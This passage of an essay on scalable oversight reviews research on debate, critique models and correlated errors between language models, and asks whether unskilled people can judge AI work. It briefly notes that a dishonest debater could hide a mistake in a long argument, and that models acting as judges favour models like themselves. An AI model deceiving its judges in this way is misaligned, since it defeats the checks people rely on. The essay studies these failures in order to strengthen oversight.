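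Debate works best when the judge lacks information that the debaters can quote. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about stories they had not read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers and could support them with quotations, which the system checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time without help. When weaker AI models judged, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 percent.

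But those judges presumably had the skill to answer most of the questions and just hadn't read the story. The verified quotations also gave them an independent check on part of each argument. A patient listening to two models debate a diagnosis might be able to check every quotation and still not know what they imply.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested this difference by including tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge saw the whole problem but was a weaker model. Debate worked better than having the judge listen to a single model that might be arguing for a wrong answer. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge was only less able. These mixed results matter more for the strong claim than the high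 scores in the story experiment do.

Earlier results with people were also mixed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that readers who saw one argument for each answer did no better than readers who saw only passages from the text. The later experiments used longer exchanges and stronger debaters, so the format may matter a great deal. Researchers have also found that debate can fail in principle, because a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither the judge nor the honest debater may be able to find.

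Written critiques have helped people find faults in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize programs written by ChatGPT. It caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. Programmers who worked with it reported fewer of these false problems than the model did alone, while catching a similar number of bugs. Because these people could already program, the experiment shows AI extending a skill rather than replacing it.

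A person without the skill could sometimes use a critique too. The manager can test a model's claim that the gym's timetable program wrongly joins two back-to-back classes by entering two such classes and looking at the result. The critique makes a fault that was hard to notice easy to check. The manager has no comparable test for a claim that the program will be hard to maintain.

### When two models make the same mistake

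A second model is most useful if it gets different questions wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

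Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A test can contain an especially tempting wrong answer or an error in its answer key, and people would probably make some of the same mistakes. But the cause makes little difference to someone using a second model as a check.

The table uses an example of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two models each get 100 wrong. In the first column, their errors are unrelated. In the second, both models get the same 40 questions wrong, an invented figure, and give the same wrong answer to 60 percent of those.

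| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both models get wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Questions on which they agree on a wrong answer | About 3 | 24 |
| First model's errors that a comparison exposes | About 97 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The overlap makes undetected errors about seven times as common. Comparing the models still exposes three-quarters of the first one's errors, a larger share than most of the human checkers caught in the earlier experiments. A second model can therefore be a valuable check, but users who assume its errors are unrelated to the first model's will trust its agreement too much.

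The two models with overlapping errors give different answers on 136 questions, and the first model is right on 60 of them. Someone still has to settle these questions, as when a doctor and an AI disagree. A third model could vote, but it may share the errors of one of the others. A majority of models that learned the same mistake is no more reliable than Goldman's crowd of experts who repeat one opinion.

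The problem may grow as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Better models make fewer mistakes, so users could still be better off. But before relying on a second model to check the first, a company should measure how much their mistakes overlap rather than assume that models from different companies make independent mistakes.

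Running a program, looking up a court decision or having a proof assistant check a proof would avoid much of this overlap, because these checks don't depend on what a language model has learned. AI can most reliably help people who lack a skill by producing something they can check in one of these ways, such as a failing test or the page number of a contradictory passage.

### What remains of the strong claim

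Besides knowledge, producing a piece of work takes invention, practice, patience and sometimes a steady hand. An assessor can do without many of these. Someone reading a proof doesn't have to find the idea behind it, and an editor doesn't have to write the book. The strong claim is wrong because it treats everything needed to produce the work as necessary for assessing it.

An assessor needs to know what would make the work wrong. Sometimes this takes little knowledge. The ten-minute lesson in logic was enough for students to recognize that answers they had been sure of were mistakes. Judging grammar takes nearly all the knowledge needed to write correct sentences. Noticing an omission also takes a lot of knowledge, because the assessor has to think of what is missing.

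The claim therefore holds best for a single output that could be wrong in many ways and has no independent check. Even then, the evidence shows that less skilled people judge less accurately, not that they can only guess.

People can judge a track record without having the skill themselves when the results are easy to count. A spectator can rank chess engines by their results, and a registry can show that a doctor is finding fewer growths than before. But these records don't show whether a particular move or examination was good. When results are unclear, as with two reasonable legal strategies, someone with the skill has to grade the past work before there is a track record to consult.
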